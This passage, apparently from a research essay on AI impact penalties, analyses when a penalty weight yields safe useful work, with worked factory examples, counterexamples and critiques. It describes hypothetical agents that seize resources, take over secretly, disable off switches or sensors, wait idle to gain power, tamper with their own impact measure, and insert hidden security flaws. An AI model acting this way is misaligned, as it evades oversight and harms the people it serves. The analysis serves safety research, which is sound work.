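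The refined form improves the lower edge. It compares the catastrophe with a satisfactory plan instead of with inaction. By switching to the catastrophe, the agent gains at most 1 − u_low in score and adds at least I_cat − I_sat in impact. No catastrophe can win while λ is above the ratio of these two, and the condition becomes

**(I_cat / I_sat − 1) × (u_high − u_low) / (1 − u_low) ≥ 1 + α**

TurnTrout considers a case where catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of reasonable plans and the best reasonable plan scores 0.3 more than the worst. The simple form gives 1 + α = 10 × 0.3 = 3, so α = 2. If the worst reasonable plan scores 0.4, the refined form gives 1 + α = 9 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 4.5. The post calls this "4.5-buffering", but by its own definition the buffer is α, which is 3.5. A later exercise in the post applies the definition correctly.

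The guarantee depends heavily on the lowest score the designer counts as satisfactory. The table varies this score while keeping the tenfold gap in impact and the top score of 0.7.

| Lowest satisfactory score | Buffer, simple form | Buffer, refined form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.25 |

A designer who will accept nothing below 0.7 gets no guarantee, because u_high and u_low are then equal. The table also shows a small exception to the post's claim that the refined form is always stronger. The two forms give the same buffer when the lowest satisfactory score is 0.1, and the simple form gives a larger one below that. Both forms are valid, so the designer can use whichever buffer is larger.

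According to TurnTrout, the theorem is attractive because the designer doesn't have to know what all the plans are or how well any particular catastrophe scores. The designer's estimate of the gap will still be informal, but it will at least measure the quantity that matters.

### Why some plan must reach the top score

The theorem's formal statement leaves one assumption unclear. It requires at least one plan with a score in the satisfactory range and an impact of at most I_sat. This could be read as allowing any score in the range, but the proof uses a plan that scores u_high, and the conclusion can fail without one.

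The following counterexample, which is not in the post, has four plans. The satisfactory range is again 0.4 to 0.7, but the only satisfactory plan scores 0.4. Another plan, a near miss, scores 0.39 and has almost no impact. The last three columns show u − λI at three weights, with the agent's choice in bold.

| Plan | u | I | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
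| Near miss | 0.39 | 0.01 | **0.388** | 0.390 | 0.390 |
| Satisfactory plan | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.395 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | −1 | **0.5** | **0.95** |

The agent never chooses the satisfactory plan, even though the gap in impact is ten and the range is 0.3 wide, which on the loose reading of the theorem implies a buffer of at least 2. As the weight decreases, the agent chooses the near miss from just below 39 down to 0.061, then switches to the catastrophe. The satisfactory plan doesn't score higher than the near miss until the weight falls to about 0.010, and by then the catastrophe scores far higher than both.

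The limit on catastrophes still holds, since the refined form of the theorem rules them out only at weights above 0.067. The guarantee of useful work fails. A designer who kept lowering the weight to get satisfactory work would see the agent fall slightly short at every setting until it caused a catastrophe.

The remedy is to set u_high to the score of a plan the agent actually has. The post's informal explanation already does this, because it uses the difference between the best and worst reasonable plans. If the agent in the counterexample also had a plan with a score of 0.7 and an impact of 1, that plan would overtake the near miss at a penalty strength of 0.313 and stay ahead of the catastrophe until the strength fell to 0.033.

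Knowing that such a plan exists also allows a stronger guarantee than the post gives. A catastrophe has to beat the plan that scores u_high, and it gains at most 1 − u_high over that plan, which is less than the 1 − u_low in the refined form. Using 1 − u_high in the formula instead gives 9 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 9, a buffer of 8 where the refined form gave 3.5. So a designer who can name one good, low-impact plan and is sure the agent can carry it out knows considerably more about the band than one who has only a range of acceptable scores.

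### Limits on scores and on risk

In every version of the theorem, the task score has an upper limit. In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, probably achieved by taking over the universe. A penalty would not stop this plan, because its score per unit of impact is far higher than that of any useful plan. TurnTrout replied that utility stays between 0 and 1, which excludes the case by assumption. The theorem does not determine how close to the upper limit a catastrophe might score, or how far below it useful work might score.

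Hobson preferred a hard limit, under which the agent picks the highest-scoring plan whose impact does not exceed a set amount. The catastrophe's score then makes no difference. In the factory, any limit from 1 up to just under 10 selects the useful plan. A hard limit in the same range would also select the satisfactory plan in the counterexample, which the penalty never does. TurnTrout favors the penalty mainly because it tends to admit catastrophes later as the constraint is loosened. With R = 1/λ, the factory's catastrophe becomes the best plan when R reaches 18, compared with a hard limit of 10. But the useful plan is also admitted later, at 2 instead of 1, so the hard limit's safe range is slightly wider in relative terms, spanning a factor of 10 rather than 9.

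Risk is a bigger problem for the theorem than the choice between a penalty and a limit. The theorem assumes that each plan either is a catastrophe or isn't, but most real plans carry some small chance of disaster. Suppose the factory agent can raise its score from 0.5 to 0.501 by skipping a safety check, at a one-in-a-million risk of setting off the catastrophe. If a plan's impact is the average over its possible outcomes, skipping the check raises it from 1 to 1.000009. The extra score outweighs the extra penalty at any weight below about 111, so the agent skips the check throughout the safe band. If the designer counts this plan as a catastrophe, the gap in impact almost disappears, and if not, the theorem does not rule it out.

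*The Oversight Game* (2025) avoids this difficulty by assuming that every unsafe policy exceeds some minimum probability of a safety violation. It models an agent and a human who can act at random, and who lose reward for oversight and receive a penalty for violations. Under the assumption, a finite penalty makes the best policy perfectly safe, but the penalty has to be larger than the greatest possible loss of reward from oversight divided by the minimum probability. As that minimum shrinks toward zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

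Agents that choose partly at random raise a similar problem. Some training methods reward an agent for varying its choices, so it doesn't always take the action with the best result. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty on failure keeps such agents safe to within any tolerance the designer chooses, though not perfectly safe. When only failure is penalized, the designer can keep raising the penalty until the remaining risk is acceptable. But the factory's owner has to stop raising an impact penalty at 0.5, because above that weight the agent no longer improves the production line.

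## The case that no safe band exists for work worth doing

The theorem guarantees useful work only if the agent has at least one plan that does the job well with little impact. Some critics doubt that such a plan exists for any job worth giving to a powerful AI. Even if catastrophes have an enormous impact, curing a major disease would too, so the ratio between the two impacts may be too small to leave a safe band.

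### When people notice what the AI did

Armstrong and Levinstein raised this objection to their own formula. Gradually lowering the weight might take the AI from idle to dangerous in a single step, but the "central failure", in their words, is that there may be no safe weight. Once people know the AI has done something, they will report it and comment on it, and the news alone could affect economic policy, philosophy and the whole future development of AI. If the AI can predict these effects, they count as impact, however small the task. Armstrong and Levinstein write that in such cases the AI "must either do nothing, or have a large impact".

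The news adds impact to anything visible. In the factory example, people would notice either the useful plan or the catastrophe, so suppose the news adds the same amount to the impact of both. The lower edge of the band depends on the difference between the two impacts, so it stays at 0.056. The upper edge is the useful plan's score divided by its impact, so it falls as the news adds more impact. If the news adds 1, the upper edge drops from 0.5 to 0.25. If the news adds 8, the upper edge drops to 0.056 and the band disappears, even though seizing the world's steel still has nine units more impact than improving a production line.

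Armstrong and Levinstein say only that this might happen in many cases, and the size of the penalty would vary a lot. It would be large for the first superintelligent AI to make a paperclip, because that would be front-page news, and much smaller for a robot that mows a lawn on a street full of similar robots.

One proposal is to keep the AI in a sealed box, mainly so that nobody can see whether it is active, but the box also keeps people from using what the AI makes. Armstrong's exploding box in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* has the same drawback, and a commenter pointed out that people might still learn one useful fact, whether the AI built the paperclip. A success might encourage its makers to do more AI research. To avoid this, the AI might disable the sensors around the box, or wait until the last few seconds before the explosion to make one paperclip. The commenter thought this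 was a fairly harmless way to fail.

The commenter who proposed the secret takeover also objected more broadly that any product people want will change the future and so have a high impact. The secret takeover makes choosing a weight harder than it was in the factory example. If the AI can earn the same task score with less predicted impact by hiding the product and controlling everyone who might find it, it will prefer the takeover to delivering the product openly at every weight above zero.

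### When the purpose is a large change

For some tasks, the result itself is a huge change, even without publicity. If an AI cured cancer, patients would notice that they were well, hospitals would lose income, the death rate would fall and the world's population would grow. A measure of change in the world would count all of these effects as impact, and nobody would want the AI to prevent them.

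Some people also hope to use a cautious AI for a single protective act, such as stopping anyone from building a dangerous AI later. If the act works, it changes the planet's whole future, as intended, so an AI heavily penalized for that change would lean toward versions of the act that are less likely to work.

The condition for a band also involves the task scores, so a high impact doesn't close the band by itself. Suppose a protective act scores 0.95, and a takeover scores 1 with only 20% more impact. The ratio of impacts, 1.2, is still larger than the ratio of scores, 1.05, so a band exists, and its upper edge is 3.8 times its lower edge. The critics must therefore also assume that the catastrophe scores noticeably higher on the task than the useful plan.

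A designer might try to reopen the gap by exempting all consequences of completing the task from the penalty, but this would also exempt catastrophic ones. Suppose someone tells an AI to paint every car pink. Owners will gasp when they see their cars, and the exemption rightly covers that. But if the AI uses paint made of self-replicating machines that then consume everything nearby, the exemption covers that too. Exempting only the good consequences would require a description of what people value, which the penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

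The designer could instead exempt only the consequences that most ways of doing the task share. Nearly any way of painting a car pink will surprise its owner, and very few involve replicating paint. This rule goes wrong when the usual consequences are bad. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should release as little radioactivity as it can, even if a typical shutdown would release more.

Some researchers conclude that low impact is the wrong goal, because people build advanced AI to have a large beneficial impact. They would penalize only side effects. On the podcast AXRP (2021), DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna defines a side effect as an impact that the agent's objective doesn't require. Breaking a vase on the way across a room is a side effect if the agent could have walked around it. Under this definition, a cancer cure could lower the death rate without penalty, but turning the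 Earth into paperclips would still count as a side effect of making them.

Krakovna doubts that any measure can be useful without some information about what people value, and credits the point to Rohin Shah. In Armstrong's example, a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This is harmless if the water is ordinary but matters if the water is special in some way, and the robot can't tell the difference without knowing what people care about. Krakovna would accept a measure that includes human preferences, for instance by giving more weight to some of the options the agent might destroy. A designer would then have to learn some of those preferences, and Krakovna is unsure how much easier this is than learning human values in general. One possible advantage is that people could still see which part of the agent's reward makes it cautious.

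For a task of limited scope, a short list of exceptions might be enough. The designer of a cancer-curing AI could exempt people feeling healthier, living longer and using more resources, and penalize all other large effects. Alternatively, the AI could use the impact measure to rank a plan's effects by size and show the largest ones to its operators before it acts. The operators would then decide which effects to allow, and their decision would not depend on a penalty weight.

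### Exempting the answer, or splitting it

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is much easier to describe the good that people want from an AI than all the harm it might do. They therefore look for ways to let a specific result through while penalizing everything else. Their simplest method exempts the AI's message. A second device sends random messages if the AI is off, so any message, O, has at least a tiny chance of appearing without the AI. The designer then compares two worlds that contain the same message:

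I = max |P(V given AI on and O) − P(V given AI off and O)|

where V stands for the values of the millions of variables that describe the world, and the maximum is over all the values they might take. If the message is a better design for the factory's production line, the line improves in both worlds, so the improvement adds nothing to the impact. If the AI also escapes and seizes the world's steel, that happens only in the first world, and the AI pays for it.

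The exemption covers everything in the message. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message can still be very dangerous. Suppose it persuades the factory's owner to hand the AI control of the company. The same words from the random device would have persuaded the owner too, so the measured impact is zero. If the resulting catastrophe scores higher on the task than the good design, no penalty weight will prevent it. The exemption can reduce the useful plan's measured impact to almost nothing, but it can also do this for any catastrophe that the AI can cause through words alone.

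The next method is based on results. An AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a random device picks one instead. If the chosen stock later outperforms all the others, the owners announce that the advice was good. The AI must keep its impact low *given that announcement*, so the world after its good advice must look much like the world after a lucky random pick. The world would look very different if the AI took over the stock exchange to make its choice win. The announcement is only a rough sign that the owners got rich, so telling the AI to bring it about would be dangerous. Using the announcement as a condition is safer, because in the comparison world the AI is off and cannot fake the success.

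A random stock pick would win one time in a thousand, and Armstrong and Levinstein describe the AI as a "probability pump" that makes such lucky outcomes more likely. They want success without the AI to be not too unlikely, so that the comparison world is fairly normal. This condition suits stock tips much better than a cure for cancer, which a random device would almost never produce.

In the paper's most ambitious example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and people want to deflect it with a laser. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is a large impact. So the designers build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice must give the correct horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser, and Bob must give the vertical one. The designers make each AI care only about the possible worlds in which the other is off.

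Alice's objective counts only the worlds without Bob, where nobody has the vertical coordinate and the laser misses whatever Alice says. The correct answer therefore has a low impact and still earns the task score, so Alice gives it, even if Alice is almost certain that Bob is on. The same holds for Bob. The designers make sure that both AIs will almost certainly be on, so the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to escape or hid something dangerous in the coordinate, the damage would also occur in the worlds without Bob, so the penalty would still apply.

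The method depends on neither AI learning that the other is switched on. If they were robots that could meet, each would have to act as though the robot in front of it were switched off, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behavior to become undefined. People also have to know how to divide the task into parts that are harmless separately and useful together. That is easy for a pair of coordinates, but nobody has shown how to do it for most research or engineering.

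Armstrong and Levinstein consider letting the AIs learn from the imagined case, where the other AI is off, general rules such as "don't take over the world", and then apply them when the other AI is on. But the AIs could also learn the rule "if the other AI is off, nothing happens; if it is on, a nuclear war starts", which fits the imagined case perfectly. Armstrong and Levinstein know of no easy way to exclude such rules.

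### Charging for power instead of change

Turner's measure gives a different answer, because an agent can change the world a great deal without becoming more powerful. If an AI sent a hospital the formula for a cancer drug and then stopped, death rates would fall, but the AI could do little that it couldn't do before. *Towards a New Impact Measure* (Turner, 2018) uses more modest examples. Making one paperclip leaves an agent with enough energy for nearly anything else, while turning a planet into paperclips uses up energy it can never get back. Making a narrow improvement to one algorithm changes an agent's abilities much less than inventing a powerful, general-purpose one.

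Turner also proves that useful work always incurs some penalty, because an action that changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal also changes how well it could achieve at least one other goal. The theorem does not establish how small the penalty can be, and the upper edge of the band depends on that.

Turner's reference action is making a single paperclip with a tiny amount of energy, and the agent's budget is some number of these impacts. A more capable agent could do more with the same budget. If it already had a solar system's worth of computing hardware, it might make several times as many paperclips. Under Armstrong's penalty, by contrast, a smarter AI is more likely to do nothing.

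Publicity can still matter when the measure is based on power. If an agent expects a good result to convince its owners to give it more computers, doing the work will increase its power. A penalty on gains is meant to discourage this, but it also discourages some useful work. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* (2019), a summary of research from DeepMind, compares penalties on both gains and losses in ability with penalties on losses alone. In one small grid world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. Agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. According to the summary, however, penalizing gains can also make it harder for an agent to bring about desirable change.

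Turner expected an agent with a good goal and this penalty to do things that are "smaller, but still good", which fits the limited tasks described earlier. But in 2018 Turner also had a more ambitious use in mind. A low-impact AI might serve as a *technical oracle* that answers research questions, helping people solve specific problems in making more powerful AI safe. Turner recognized that using the oracle's answers would not be low impact in any straightforward sense, and hoped to find a way around this.

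### What people need AI for

In 2019, Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner's research but doubted that work on impact measures would make much progress on the core problems of AI alignment. Turner responded with *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, which asked other researchers for their reasons. Turner distinguished the doubt that measuring impact may be too hard from the doubt that even a complete solution may not be useful. Turner also listed some reasons, including that nobody had explained how low-impact agents would help the world reach a good and stable future.

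The post also quotes an argument by Paul Christiano, who had doubted in 2012 that an impact measure could permit real tasks. Christiano wants AI to help design and enforce agreements on dangerous technologies, build better-aligned AI, negotiate, manage the effects of AI and improve institutions. All of this work is meant to change where the world is going. In the disaster Christiano considers most likely, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, and people understand less of what is happening. Over months or years, without any sudden seizure of power, they lose the ability to choose a direction. Christiano asks in what sense this outcome has a higher impact than the work people wanted from AI. If it doesn't, the catastrophe gap is close to 1, and reducing the impact of useful work doesn't help unless the AI also stops doing what people need.

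Christiano describes one situation in which low impact would be valuable. People might have the technology to transform the world quickly, all agree not to use it that way, and worry mainly about transforming it by accident. But he considers this situation quite unlikely and without precedent.

Turner replied that a good measure would limit each agent to a small effect on the world and prevent sudden jumps in its abilities, which could slow the drift. This would help if the danger came from a few agents, but the small effects of millions could add up. Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. By 2020, Turner was citing gradual drift as one reason he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI.

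The two sides agree about many tasks. Turner would not expect a low-impact agent to protect the world alone, and the critics have little reason to deny that it could put apples on plates, at least where nobody finds this remarkable. They differ most over research that makes AI safer, which was the purpose of Turner's technical oracle and is on Christiano's list of high-impact jobs. If the penalty measures change in the world, this research would probably fall outside the band, because a good answer could affect every AI built afterward. If the penalty measures the agent's own power, the research might fall inside, provided that the agent gains nothing from its answers.

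## The case that a safe band may exist but cannot be found or held

Even if some weight makes the agent do useful work safely, somebody has to find it. Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that the obvious method, lowering the weight bit by bit from a very high value, is safe, because nobody knows the right weight or how fast to approach it.

### One step too far

Armstrong and Levinstein draw the penalty's weight on two dials. The first, which matches what people tend to imagine, has a wide safe zone between the settings where the AI does nothing and the settings where it is dangerous. On the second, the do-nothing and dangerous settings almost touch, so a designer could try a million settings at which the AI does nothing and then skip the safe zone in the next step.

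How small the steps have to be depends on the width of the band. Suppose the designer divides the weight by k at each step. The last idle weight is at or above the band's upper edge, so the next weight could be as low as the upper edge divided by k. The designer is sure to land in the band only if

**upper edge ≥ k × lower edge**

In the factory, the upper edge of the band is nine times the lower one, so a designer who halves the weight each time can't skip the band. Dividing by ten could skip it, for example by going from 0.51, where the agent is idle, to 0.051, where it takes the steel. If the useful plan scored only 0.15, the band would run from 0.094 to 0.15, and even halving could skip it by going from 0.16 to 0.08.

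*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same point about any fixed step size and adds that other common tuning procedures have the same flaw. Smaller steps help, but the designer doesn't know in advance how small they need to be.

While the agent stays idle, the designer knows the weight hasn't reached the dangerous zone, but has almost no warning of how close that zone is. In a second factory, suppose seizing the steel has an impact of 2.1 instead of 10. The agents in both factories stay idle at every weight above 0.5 and start improving the production line just below it. The first agent keeps doing this until the weight falls to 0.056, but the second takes the steel once the weight falls below 0.455, a further cut of only 9%.

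A commenter on Turner's 2018 proposal gave a reason to expect abrupt changes. An agent that collects money gains both task score and power. Suppose each million dollars adds 0.01 to the task score and 0.1 to the impact, up to $100 million. The agent collects nothing if the penalty weight is above 0.1 and all $100 million if it is below 0.1, so no weight makes it prefer a modest sum. Turner replied that the task score has a ceiling, so extra money must eventually bring diminishing returns. If the first few million add more to the score than later ones do, the agent will stop partway at some weights. The width of the band depends on how quickly the returns diminish.

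The same commenter worried that an agent might wait on purpose. If it expects people to keep relaxing the penalty as long as it does nothing, doing nothing is a route to power, and its first visible action might come far too late. Turner answered that the agent judges its future plans by its present penalty weight, so it would gain nothing by waiting for a more lightly penalized successor, which would in effect have a different objective. The commenter suggested testing an agent, switching it off and starting afresh each time.

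### A band that moves

A designer who finds the safe band still has to keep the penalty's strength inside it. The band's edges depend on which plans the agent can carry out and how much impact it predicts for each, and both can change as the agent learns.

Suppose the factory's owner sets the weight at 0.1. The useful plan's result is 0.4 and the catastrophe's is 0, so the agent improves the production line. Then the agent learns to seize the steel quietly, through the software that runs the mills, and the impact measure gives this version an impact of 2 instead of 10. The catastrophe now has twice the useful plan's impact and twice its score, so the band closes, with both edges at 0.5. At the unchanged weight of 0.1, the useful plan's result is still 0.4, but the catastrophe's has risen to 0.8, so the agent seizes the steel.

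The catastrophe's impact can fall further from 10 at some weights than at others before the agent prefers the catastrophe to the useful plan. The table shows the limit for each weight.

| Weight (λ) | Agent switches to the catastrophe when its impact falls below |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2.1 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 6 |
| 0.06 | 9.3 |

A designer who is unsure about catastrophes should therefore stay close to the upper edge, which depends only on the useful plan. In 2018, Turner similarly advised stopping as soon as the agent is useful, because nobody knows which new plans the next setting will allow until they try it. Turner also accepted another researcher's warning that people using the method may get greedy. For example, the owner of a factory running well with the penalty at 0.45 may be tempted to lower it to 0.3.

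A better understanding of the world can also move the upper edge. An agent that foresees more of the consequences of its actions will assign more impact to ordinary work. Armstrong considered this a safe kind of error, since the agent stops. Lindner and colleagues agree that highly capable predictors will tend toward inaction, but they oppose weakening the agent's predictions, because it needs good ones to avoid side effects.

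An agent that has gone idle may also become dangerous when its owner lowers the weight. Suppose the measure has a maximum of 10, and the agent comes to realize that everything it does affects nearly everything else, so the useful plan's impact rises to 10 as well. At a weight of 0.2, the agent goes idle, and its owner starts lowering the weight again. The useful plan and the catastrophe now have the same impact, so the catastrophe has the better result at every weight. When the weight drops just below 0.1, the agent starts acting again, and it seizes the steel first. Researchers call this a *treacherous context change*, in which the penalty works while the agent has a simple picture of the world but fails once the agent understands more, perhaps when it is already too clever for anyone to shut down.

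The planning horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent looks, can matter just as much. Suppose the useful plan earns 0.5 per day and the catastrophe earns 1 per day, but each has its impact only once. For an agent that plans one day ahead, the band runs from 0.056 to 0.5, as before. For an agent that plans ten days ahead, the scores are ten times as large and the impacts are unchanged, so the band runs from 0.56 to 5. Every weight that was safe for the first agent therefore leads the second to catastrophe. The designer can prevent this shift by rescaling the total score to lie between 0 and 1, but a longer horizon may also make new catastrophes possible, such as a takeover that needs years of preparation.

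Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that an agent might change the measure itself. The agent calculates its penalty from its own predictions, so modifying the part of itself that makes them, or the data going into that part, could change the impact scores. They are not fully reassured by the expectation that an agent committed to low impact would preserve that commitment in its future versions. A careless definition of the penalty might refer to whatever a certain piece of hardware outputs, and the agent could alter the hardware.

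### The same agent somewhere else

A weight that suits one setting may not suit the next. The commenter who worried about waiting also imagined an agent driving a car through a narrow tunnel into a busy intersection. A weight that works in the tunnel, where the car can do little, could make the agent shut down at the intersection, where every action has large effects. Turner thought the agent would foresee the problem and avoid driving step by step, perhaps by building a self-driving car that it could start with one action.

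Lindner and colleagues discuss environments where small causes have large effects. If even ordinary movements change the future a great deal, the agent stays idle unless the penalty's weight is very small, and the penalty may then be too weak to prevent harm. They see less of a problem if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have such large effects, because the agent can do its normal work without them.

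In another of their examples, an AI runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce harmless oxygen and others produce something toxic. If the toxic reaction produces less waste, the AI chooses it. No weight on the penalty fixes this, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one risks poisoning the neighbors. If the toxic reaction produced the most waste instead, the same penalty could work well.

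Research on *safe reinforcement learning*, which trains agents to earn reward while limiting a cost that the designer has specified, offers some evidence on how much the right weight varies. The cost is usually simpler than an impact measure, but the designer still has to choose how heavily to weight it. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program chooses the weight up to a cap that the researchers set. In a simulated drone task, the average cost was more than 13 times the allowed level with a cap of 2, but well under that level with a cap of 5. In a task where costs were already low, large caps could reduce the reward unnecessarily. Still, a single cap of 5 worked well across the tasks the researchers tried.

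*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000, each roughly three times the one before. In a simulated driving task called CarGoal, none of them met the selection rule, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest. Their procedure also required running the agent with no penalty, to see how much reward it lost at each weight. That is harmless in a simulation, but nobody could safely make the same comparison with an agent capable of seizing a country.

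### Many agents at once

The weight limits each agent separately. Since task scores don't exceed 1, an agent never chooses a plan with an impact above 1/λ, but n such agents could have a combined impact of n/λ. The total is guaranteed not to exceed 10, the impact of seizing the steel, only if the weight is at least n/10. But no agent will improve a production line unless the weight is below 0.5. The guarantee therefore covers at most four agents.

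This limit is crude because impacts don't always add up to a catastrophe. Twenty better production lines, for example, would not. The limit matters more when small changes build on one another, as in the gradual loss of control that Christiano describes.

Armstrong noticed a different problem with groups of AIs. Suppose two AIs have the same task, and each would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do everything anyway, so each calculates that its own actions make almost no difference. This is true of seizing the steel as well as improving the production line, and no penalty weight can prevent a catastrophe whose measured impact is near zero. A single AI might create the same problem by building a backup of itself.

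Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. Each would consider only the worlds in which the others are off, as Alice and Bob do with the laser. In those worlds, doing nothing leaves the steel in place, so seizing it has its full impact of 10 again. They call this a patch for one problem, and warn that patching tends to stop only "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

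### Starting from estimates

The main reply to the two dials is that a designer doesn't have to search blindly, because Turner's theorem requires only cautious bounds. In the earlier example, every catastrophe has an impact of at least 10, while satisfactory plans have an impact of at most 1 and scores that span 0.3. No catastrophe can win at a weight above 0.1, and no inadequate plan can win at a weight below 0.3. The designer could start at 0.17 and get satisfactory work on the first try. Either impact bound could be wrong by a factor of 1.7 and that weight would still work.

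The bounds have to be in the units of the agent's measure. TurnTrout illustrates this with an exercise in which a team has proved that its AI has a buffer of 1 and plans to start at a setting equivalent to λ = 1. Nobody has shown that 1 is a safe place to start, because the buffer is only a ratio. If a different measure gave the factory's useful plan an impact of 0.001 and the catastrophe 0.01, the buffer would still be 8, but the band would run from 56 to 500, and an agent with a weight of 1 would take the steel immediately.

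Turner's 2018 remedy measures impact in paperclips, using the reference action described earlier. At each step, the agent recalculates the impact of making one paperclip and sets its ImpactUnit to the smallest nonzero result so far, so a single overestimate can't permanently loosen the penalty. Any action the agent expects to enlarge the unit gets a penalty of 1.01, more than the highest possible task score, so the agent has no reason to inflate the unit to make room for a bigger plan. If the unit comes out as zero, every action gets that penalty and the agent stops.

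TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance of one paperclip's impact and raising it by one paperclip at a time. The allowance is 1/λ, the impact whose penalty cancels a full point of score. The first increase halves the weight λ, and every later change is proportionally smaller, so a buffer of 1 is enough to prevent overshooting if the first setting is safe. The search could take a long time. If a paperclip has a thousandth of the useful plan's impact, the factory agent will stay idle for about 2,000 settings, whereas halving the weight every time would reach the band in 11 steps.

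Re-estimating the unit protects against changes that scale all impacts by the same factor. If something halves every impact score, the paperclip's score halves too, and the penalties stay the same. Re-estimating doesn't help when only the catastrophe's impact falls from 10 to 2, because the paperclip's impact hasn't changed.

So the designer still has to know roughly how many paperclips' worth of impact separates useful work from disaster. The upper edge of the band is fairly easy to set, since it takes only one good plan that the agent can definitely carry out. The lower edge requires a minimum impact that holds for every possible catastrophe, including those nobody has imagined, and that remains valid as the agent becomes more capable. A cautious estimate of this minimum is much easier to make than a complete list of plans, but the guarantee fails if even one catastrophe has a smaller impact.

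### Letting the weight adjust itself

Some researchers would rather not choose a weight. Lindner and colleagues point out that a weight can stand in for a limit on impact, with λ as the penalty per unit of impact at which the agent would choose to respect the limit. A designer could state the limit and let a program find λ. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, adjusts the weight in this way because a fixed one makes the balance between reward and safety sensitive to the designer's choice.

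The standard adjustment reacts only after the cost limit has been exceeded. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for an agent whose behavior is fixed, the penalty stays at zero while the average cost is within the limit and switches on after a violation. If cost estimates arrive late, the penalty can also lag behind changes in behavior. These delays may be acceptable for a robot that has occasional minor collisions.

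Overman and Bayati, who write that AUP offers no principled way to choose the weight for a given safety target, adjust it while the agent is working:

**new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)**

The loss scores how badly the last action turned out, from 0 to 1, the target is the average loss the designer will accept, and η sets how fast the weight moves. The long-run average loss provably settles at or below the target, even if circumstances keep changing. In a test on 300 software tasks, where a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert a security flaw, a target of 10% gave an actual rate of 9.7%. In another test, the chance of such an instruction jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, and the rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target. These results are good evidence that a program can follow a moving band when individual failures are tolerable.

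The same rule would be dangerous in the factory. Suppose the weight starts at 0.2, with a target of 1% and η = 0.1. Every day without a loss lowers the weight by 0.001. After 145 such days it reaches 0.055, just below the band, and the agent seizes the steel. The average loss is then one in 146, or 0.7%, which is within the target. A target of zero would stop the weight from drifting down, but then the rule could never lower a weight that was too high, and the designer would again have to choose one by hand. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The method also needs a default action that is known to be safe, and feedback on how each action turned out.

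A designer can let the failures happen in a simulation instead. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing an agent in increasingly realistic environments, some with deliberately extreme conditions, much as banks test trading programs. This can reveal the lower edge of the band without hurting anyone, but only if the simulation contains the catastrophe and the agent is already able to find it.

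## Whether catastrophes score high on measures that can be written down

Both edges of the safe band depend on impact scores, which the agent calculates from a formula. Seizing the world's steel is an enormous change by ordinary standards, but the penalty prevents it only if the formula gives it a high score. Some formulas score useful work nearly as high as a catastrophe, which lowers the band's upper edge and raises its lower edge. Others let the agent reduce the catastrophe's score, which raises the lower edge until it passes the upper one.

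### When every act changes everything

Anything an agent does has some effect on everything else. Twitching a thumb moves atoms whose gravity very slightly disturbs other atoms across the galaxy, and chaotic systems such as the weather turn small disturbances into large ones. A measure that counted the particles an action affects would therefore give every action the maximum score.

Comparing complete descriptions of the future fails for a similar reason. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that an exact world either contains the running AI or doesn't, so its probability is zero in one of the two cases being compared. The measured difference between the two futures is therefore at its maximum whether the AI makes a paperclip or conquers the Earth.

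The safe band disappears once the useful plan's impact reaches half the catastrophe's, because the catastrophe has twice the useful plan's task score. When the useful plan has an impact score of 5 and the catastrophe has 10, both edges of the band are at 0.1. There is therefore also no safe band if every act in the factory has the maximum impact score of 10.

A measure that has reached its maximum also adds no penalty for deliberate harm. If making breakfast has already changed the weather as much as the measure can register, the agent's penalty does not increase when it steers a hurricane into a city.

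Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse variables avoid this, because two worlds that agree on every listed variable count as the same. The designer has to leave out variables too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption. A whole county's electricity consumption could be included if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from noise.

Even with a good list of variables, the score depends heavily on how the formula combines the differences. Suppose there are thirty yes-or-no variables, each an independent coin toss if the AI is off, so their roughly one billion combinations are all equally likely. The useful plan fixes one variable at "yes", and the catastrophe fixes fifteen.

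In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong considers adding up the changes in probability over all the combinations. The useful plan then scores 1 and the catastrophe scores just under 2, because the total can never exceed 2. Since the catastrophe also has twice the task score, there is no safe band. Armstrong and Levinstein use only the largest change in any one combination's probability. The catastrophe then scores about 33,000 times as much as the useful plan, and the safe band is very wide. But this formula gives a score of zero to any catastrophe that leaves all thirty variables as unpredictable as before.

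### Counting only what the agent can predict

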